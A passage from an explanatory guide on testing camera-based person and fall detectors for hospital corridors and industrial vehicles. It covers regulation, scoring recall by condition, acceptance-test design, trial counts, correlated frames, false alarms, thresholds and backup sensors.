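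It is unclear whether any camera that relies on machine learning has a certificate for stopping a vehicle or machine to protect people. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype person detector for work beside robots. The German guide, updated in July 2026, discusses "certifiable" AI and explains that certification would have to cover the network, the electronics and the connection to the vehicle. A buyer should therefore check whether a supplier's certificate covers person detection or only the camera's hardware.

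The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to INRS, the French occupational safety institute, it introduces requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. An independent body will have to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour is based on machine learning. It is less clear how this wording applies to the "frozen" networks described in the German guide, which learn during development but not after installation.

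For manned forklifts, the Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV guide stresses that assistance systems are not safety systems and that the driver remains responsible. It cites VDI 4482, a German guideline that tells sites to check whether their risk assessment permits an assistance system or calls for a safety system. A site can't count on a camera that only warns the driver to stop the truck, but the camera can still prevent accidents and may cause fewer needless alarms than a radar that reacts to every rack.

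A driverless truck can use a camera to slow down early while relying on a certified scanner to stop. The scanner's stopping zone has to match the truck's actual speed. If the camera should slow the truck from 2 m/s to 1 m/s but misses a person, the truck still needs 3 m to stop. It would hit the person if the zone had been shortened to 1 m on the assumption that the camera works.

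## How can a site find its detector's limits and guard against them?

Suppliers often describe a detector with one overall score, such as a recall of 95%. That score is an average over the supplier's test images, which may include few of the conditions in which a site will depend on the detector. A site can learn more by scoring the detector separately in each condition and by staging difficult conditions in front of its own cameras.

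### Why one overall score hides failures

Suppose a hospital tests a corridor camera on 1,000 images, each with one person in it:

| Condition | People | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, lights on | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Standing, at night | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Lying on the floor, lights on | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Lying on the floor, at night | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 95% |

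Overall recall is 95%, but the detector misses seven of the ten people lying on the floor at night. Splitting the results by one factor at a time shows only part of the problem, because recall is 86% for everyone at night and 60% for everyone on the floor.

Ten people are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the detector finds three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 7% to 65%. Each score should therefore appear with the number of people it is based on.

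False alarms can't be sorted by posture or by how much of the body is hidden, because there is no real person in them. For this reason, Bayzidi and colleagues used only recall when they studied properties of individual pedestrians. A site can sort its false alarms by camera, hour and lighting instead.

### What scoring by condition has found

In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) scored sea-creature detectors separately for each condition. They trained a small YOLO26 model, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR on most of a set of 18,852 underwater images and tested them on a fifth of it. The table gives the gap in mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over the three detectors.

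| Higher-scoring condition | Lower-scoring condition | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blue water | Natural colours | 20 |
| High visibility | Low visibility | 17 |
| Large objects | Small objects | 16 |
| Complex background | Simple background | 15 |
| Bright image | Dark image | 10 |
| View from the front | View from above | 6 |

Differences in visibility probably explain the result for backgrounds, which is surprising because clutter should make objects harder to detect. Almost all the images with simple backgrounds also had low visibility, since murky water hides the texture of the seabed. Blue water probably scored well for a similar reason, since 60% of the blue images had high visibility, compared with 10% of all images. A hospital could similarly blame a corridor's patterned floor for misses that happen because most of the footage there was recorded at night.

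Faster R-CNN scored 6 points lower in crowded scenes than in sparse ones, while YOLO26 scored 4 points higher and RT-DETR 13 points higher. Wille and colleagues suggest that non-maximum suppression, which only Faster R-CNN uses, may partly explain the difference. A site that replaces its detector therefore can't assume that the new one has the same weak spots.

The labels were also less reliable in difficult conditions. When professionals relabelled 4,260 of the images, the number of labelled animals rose from 34,433 to 72,982. Corrections were about four times as frequent in images with small objects as in those with large ones, and about 2.5 times as frequent in dark images as in bright ones. As in COCO, missing labels make correct detections look like false alarms. They also hide real misses. A staged test largely avoids this problem because the testers know where the person is.

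Statistical models can help separate the effects of conditions that occur together. In *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) analysed 529 birds recorded by fixed cameras at nest boxes. A fine-tuned RT-DETR found 90% of the birds overall, but only 78% of the darkest ones and 77% of those in the most cluttered scenes. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the odds of detection while the others stay fixed. The effect of clutter on RT-DETR almost disappeared, and brightness and contrast had by far the strongest links to misses. These two factors were also the strongest for Mask R-CNN and SAM 3.

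One reason for caution about these links is that the regression associates higher brightness with more RT-DETR misses, even though the darkest birds had the lowest recall when the researchers looked at brightness alone. Brightness and contrast may vary together too closely for the regression to separate their effects. The regression also had few misses to analyze, about 51 for RT-DETR and about 17 for Mask R-CNN. Arriaga Santana and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and don't claim that the factors cause the misses.

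Bayzidi and colleagues, however, didn't find brightness or contrast to be limiting factors. They counted a factor as limiting only if recall followed the factor itself and not how common each level of it was in the data. Occlusion had the strongest effect. The other limiting factors were distance, the pedestrian's height in the image, crowding, fog, wet ground and three measures of edge strength, including how clearly a person's outline stands out from the background. The researchers advise against dismissing brightness and contrast before testing on more balanced data. Whether misses come from a factor itself or from its rarity in the data matters to a site mainly when choosing a remedy. If a detector misses people in the dark because it was trained on few dark images, adding more of them may help.

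### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A list of conditions includes only those that somebody thought of. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches labelled images for other groups of objects on which a detector fails. A language model generates descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", from general knowledge and captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description. The tool keeps a description if errors are more common among the objects that fit it better.

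The researchers tested the tool on more than 12,000 images in which experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Of the tool's ten highest-ranked examples for each kind, 73% were correct on average, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Real footage would probably be harder, because the researchers had replaced all errors outside the 21 kinds with correct answers.

The groups can also guide training. After ordinary fine-tuning on images with bicycles, Faster R-CNN scored 28.58 mAP on bicycles. When the researchers gave extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people, it scored 33.59.

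Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may miss failures that are rare in the test images. For example, there were too few cars largely hidden by trees to judge whether the detector failed on them as a group. If a hospital's footage contains nobody lying on the floor at night, the hospital has to stage that situation to find out how often the detector would miss such a person.

### Planning an acceptance test for a corridor camera

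Before testing a corridor camera that has to find a person on the floor, a hospital can define success for a whole event, for example that an alarm reaches a nurse's phone within 30 seconds of a person lying down. The test then covers the network, the alarm rules and the phone as well as the detector.

The time limit matters because a detection can come too late. In *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (2026), a patient-monitoring system raised no false fall alarms and detected 73% of falls. But its timing was off by a median of 22 seconds, and by more than 83 seconds for about one fall in ten.

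Next, the hospital lists the conditions that are likely to matter:

| Factor | Levels to test |
|---|---|
| Distance | 4 m, 8 m, 14 m |
| Light | Daylight, ceiling lamps, night lighting |
| Position | Across the view, feet towards the camera, curled up |
| Share of the body hidden | None, about a third, about two-thirds |
| Clothing | Lighter than the floor, darker, nearly the same colour |

A quick calculation can reveal weak spots. If the camera from the earlier example is mounted 3 m above the floor, a person lying 14 m away with their feet towards it is only about 14 pixels high and 11 wide in the shrunken image. The hospital can expect poor detection there and may decide to move the camera before testing.

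Five factors at three levels each make 243 (3⁵) combinations, so testing each combination 300 times would take 72,900 trials. Testing one factor at a time would be much quicker but could miss joint effects, like the collapse that Zhao and colleagues measured when both the pose and the background were unfamiliar.

A practical compromise is an orthogonal array, a standard experimental design that needs only 18 combinations to include every pair of levels, such as "14 m" with "night lighting", twice. The factors vary independently, which also avoids the problem in the underwater images, where conditions varied together. The design can still miss a failure that occurs only when three or more factors combine.

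The hospital therefore adds the hardest combinations that could plausibly happen there, which night staff can help to identify. One might be a patient in a dark dressing gown lying at the far end of the corridor at night, two-thirds hidden by a linen trolley. The camera can't record a person behind a closed door, so the hospital skips that trial and marks the area on the floor plan as not covered.

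Ten trials of each of the 18 combinations and 30 of each of four worst cases add up to 300 trials, which take 15 hours at three minutes each.

### Staging the falls

The trials should use the installed camera with the final software and settings, because results on prepared images may not match those in live use. Yeghiyan and colleagues' spill detector had a perfect score on prepared pairs of colour and thermal images, but not in live trials.

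Testers can mark distances on the floor with tape. Wei and colleagues did this for their industrial vehicle, with a mark at every metre from 3 to 40 m and lines at different angles. They also used a long cord to pull a traffic marker on a small trolley, so that the people moving it stayed out of view. A hospital could do the same with a mannequin, but should also use human volunteers in some trials, because a detector may respond differently to a mannequin.

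Staged falls differ from real ones in ways that can affect a test's result. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested a thermal fall-screening system on staged falls by adults much younger than the people it is meant to protect. Older people's real falls are slower and more varied, and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms. The laboratory performers also got up within seconds, which made several falls look deliberate to the model. Volunteers should therefore perform some slow slides down a wall or out of a wheelchair, and stay on the floor until the time limit has passed.

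In the same study's home test, the camera's view included the floor on only one of eight days, so only nine falls were visible. Checking the view before the first trial avoids running trials in which falls are out of view.

### How many trials are enough?

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

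p = 3/n

If a detector has no misses in n trials, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss. After only ten such trials, the rate could still be as high as 26% (the 3/n approximation is less accurate for small n).

Each miss raises the number of trials needed:

| Misses in the test | Trials to support a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
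|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. Repeating a failed test gives bad detectors more chances to pass. A detector that misses 1% of people has a 5% chance of passing one 300-trial test and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The hospital should set the number of trials and the number of misses it will accept before it starts.

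The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Even if all 300 corridor trials succeed, each worst case was tested only 30 times, so its miss rate could still be almost 10%.

### Why frames do not count as trials

A camera recording 10 frames per second produces 300 frames of a person who lies on the floor for 30 seconds. These frames don't count as 300 independent trials, because the person, pose, light and background barely change. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains that images of the same surroundings are correlated, so a detector's responses to them are strongly correlated.

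Statisticians have a formula for how much information such a sample contains. If each event supplies m frames and the results of any two frames from the same event have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. For 100 staged falls with 50 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 5,000 frames are worth about 111 trials, barely more than the number of falls.

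The correlation between misses also limits how much checking more frames can help. Suppose a detector never recognises 5% of people in their current pose and misses each of the others in a random 10% of frames. Its miss rate for single frames is 14.5%. If all misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in ten frames in a row would be 0.145¹⁰, or about 4 in a billion. The real figure is 5%, because the detector misses the same 5% of people in every frame.

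Whether an error repeats from frame to frame depends on its cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent between frames, but not those caused by a car's reflective surface, because the surface stays the same. By the same reasoning, errors caused by image noise in a corridor are probably less likely to repeat than errors caused by a patient's blanket.

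*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines a momentary miss as one where the detector's score drops in one frame but is high in the frames just before and after it. This is the kind of miss that checking several frames can correct. Testers can check for it by recording how long each run of misses lasts.

Missed detections are more dangerous when they come in long runs, as with the gaps in the crowd videos. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a driving scenario in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

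Tracking software can also be wrong if it treats a detector's errors as independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a well-tracked car that a lidar-based detector misses three times in a row. If the software treats each miss as independent, with a probability of 5%, its estimate of the chance that the car is still there falls from 99.9% to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate is 87.5%.

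Persistent false alarms cause the opposite mistake. In another of Motro and Ghosh's examples, the detector repeatedly reports a group of roadside objects as a vehicle. Each report has a 15% chance of being genuine, but after four of them, a tracker that treats the reports as independent calculates a 99.8% probability that the vehicle exists. Allowing for persistent false alarms improved tracking with all the detectors they tested, but allowing for persistent misses made little difference with the strongest one.

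In the corridor test, each time someone lies down counts as one trial, no matter how many frames the camera records. Testers should change the person, exact position and clothing details between trials, and spread the trials over several days. Thirty trials with the same volunteer on the same spot would mostly measure one situation.

### Counting false alarms

Staged falls measure only misses. To measure false alarms, the hospital also has to run the detector during normal work. *TaFall* (2026) did this for a thermal fall detector, recording for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities. It then sorted the false alarms into five causes, which helps developers decide what to fix.

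The 3/n rule also works for days. If a camera raises no false alarms in 27 days, the test supports a false-alarm rate below about one every nine days, provided false alarms occur independently.

Normal days may include few of the actions that look most like a fall, so the hospital should stage these as well. Someone can kneel to tie a shoe, sit on the floor with a child or drop a bag of laundry. Testers record these results separately, because the share of staged actions that cause an alarm does little to predict the number of alarms per day.

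### Writing down the limits

The hospital groups the results by place and lighting and records where staff may rely on the alarm. The groups should be fixed before the test, because it is easy to find a flattering grouping afterwards. Invented results for the 18 planned combinations might look like this:

| Where and when | Trials | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
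| Up to 8 m, lights on | 80 | 0 | 4% | Staff may rely on the alarm |
| Up to 8 m, at night | 40 | 1 | 11% | Use the alarm together with regular rounds |
| 14 m, lights on | 40 | 4 | 21% | Use the alarm only as an extra check |
| 14 m, at night | 20 | 9 | 65% | Treat the area as not covered |

The hospital decides which miss rates are acceptable. Staff should also look for patterns within each row. If all four misses at 14 m with the lights on involve people two-thirds hidden by linen trolleys, moving the trolleys may solve the problem. Worst-case results need their own rows, because mixing them in would make the other rows look worse than they are.

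The record should also give the software version, the threshold, the camera's position and the date, so that staff can tell when the results no longer apply.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Before the acceptance test, the hospital needs to choose a threshold. It can run trial recordings at several thresholds and estimate the yearly cost of each one:

cost = missed falls × cost of a missed fall + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

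Suppose the corridor has 12 falls a year, and the hospital considers a missed fall as bad as 500 needless walks by a nurse.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarms per week | Missed falls per year | Yearly cost in needless walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25% | 1 | 3.0 | 1,552 |
| 0.40 | 10% | 5 | 1.2 | 860 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 30 | 0.6 | 1,860 |

By this formula, the middle threshold is best, but the result depends on how bad the hospital considers a missed fall. If it considers one as bad as 5,000 walks, the lowest threshold is best. The formula also leaves out the alarm fatigue that 30 false alarms a week may cause.

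The hospital needs measured miss rates because a model's confidence scores can be far from the actual probability that a detection is correct. In *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, the model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 45 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the difference between the share of markers detected and the false detection rate. This gives a percentage point of each the same weight, regardless of the consequences of a miss or a false detection. With these settings, their combined camera and lidar system detected 99.9% of markers in the tuning data, with almost no false detections. It did worse on both measures in the final results given earlier. Different test conditions could explain this gap, but settings also tend to perform best on the data used to choose them,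 so the acceptance test needs new trials.

### Detecting a blocked, moved or dark camera

The camera may later stop delivering the kind of picture the hospital tested. The detector's confidence is a poor warning of this, because it can stay high when the target is hidden. The brightness, sharpness and landmark checks described earlier measure the picture directly, and a separate signal can show whether the camera is still sending new frames.

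Staff can test these checks by covering the lens, turning the camera a few degrees and switching off the lamps. They should also count false alarms. The case for using these checks rests mainly on engineering judgement. The Tesla crashes described earlier show that a visibility warning can fail or come too late, but not how much harm a working one prevents.

Software can also look for individual misses. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses the movement of pixels between frames to check whether a pedestrian's boxes are consistent over time. If the movement suggests that somebody should still be where the detector reports nobody, the software flags a likely miss. The method was accurate and raised few false alarms on a large driving dataset. The researchers suggest using it while a detector is running, but their experiments don't show whether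 it prevents accidents. It also needs evidence from other frames, so it probably can't help with someone the detector never finds.

The alarm log contains only events that triggered the software, so a site can't find misses from the log alone. In the thermal system tested in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, a fall that doesn't trigger the screening stage is never reviewed. A hospital can compare its alarm log with incident reports and with falls that staff discover themselves.

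### Periodic tests and retests

A staged fall every week checks the whole chain from camera to phone. If the system has stopped working, the first test reveals it, but smaller changes take much longer to notice. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, the first miss in weekly tests comes after ten weeks on average. The hospital therefore also needs a larger test from time to time, and has to judge how often based on how quickly the site changes.

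A detector needs retesting straight after changes such as new software, a different threshold, new lamps, a moved camera, rearranged furniture or new uniforms. There is good evidence that software changes can have large side effects. For example, one detector's COCO score collapsed after Pathak and colleagues fine-tuned it on street scenes.

A drop in false alarms after an update does not show whether the detector still catches real events. *SiFall* (2023) tested a fall detector that uses radio signals and updates its model during use. Over three days, one person living in the test room performed 204 actions that resembled falls. False alarms dropped from nine on the first day to one on the third, partly because the updated model no longer flagged the person sitting down on the sofa. The researchers then staged falls to check that the system still detected them. It detected 94.1%, missing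 only a roll out of bed.

The hospital can test new software within hours by running it on saved recordings of the original trials, and repeat only some of those trials live. But the recordings don't show the effects of new lamps or camera settings, so those changes need live trials.

### Choosing a second kind of sensor

A second sensor is most useful if it fails for different reasons than the camera. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the camera worked well until about 20 minutes after sunset, when its boxes became inaccurate, while low light hardly affected the lidar. But a second sensor that helps at night can make the system worse by day. In the main test, as described earlier, the combined system found no more markers than the camera alone and made more false detections.

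Radio sensing and thermal cameras don't need visible light, so either can help in a corridor that is dark at night. Thermal sensing may also suit bathrooms, where an ordinary camera would be too intrusive. In a bathroom test reported in *TaFall*, heat reflections from shower water didn't disturb fall detection. The evidence for radio sensing in *SiFall* is promising but limited, because the three-day test involved one person in one room. It doesn't show how well the system would work in a busy corridor, and failing to detect someone rolling out of bed would be serious on a ward.

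The hospital can measure the benefit of a second sensor by running it alongside the camera during the same 300 trials. Suppose the camera misses 20 falls and the second sensor misses 18. If their misses are unrelated, they should both miss only about one fall (20 × 18 / 300 = 1.2). If they both miss ten, they share a weakness, and the second sensor catches only half of the falls the camera misses, even though it catches 94% of falls overall. The hospital should also count the combined system's false alarms.

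### What to do when the view is poor

When a check finds that the camera has a poor view, the site's software should switch to a safe default, such as stopping a driverless truck. In a hospital corridor, the software can alert a nurse that the camera isn't working properly, and staff can check the corridor in person until it works again. This advice also rests on engineering judgement. A safe default is needed because a detector that can't find people in a dark picture gives no evidence that the corridor is empty.

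A default that relies on staff has to be one they can keep up. If the view is poor for six hours every night, checking the corridor every 15 minutes means 24 checks a night, and a person who falls may still wait up to 15 minutes for help. If the ward doesn't have enough staff for that, better lighting or a second sensor is more realistic than a rule that nurses will soon stop following.
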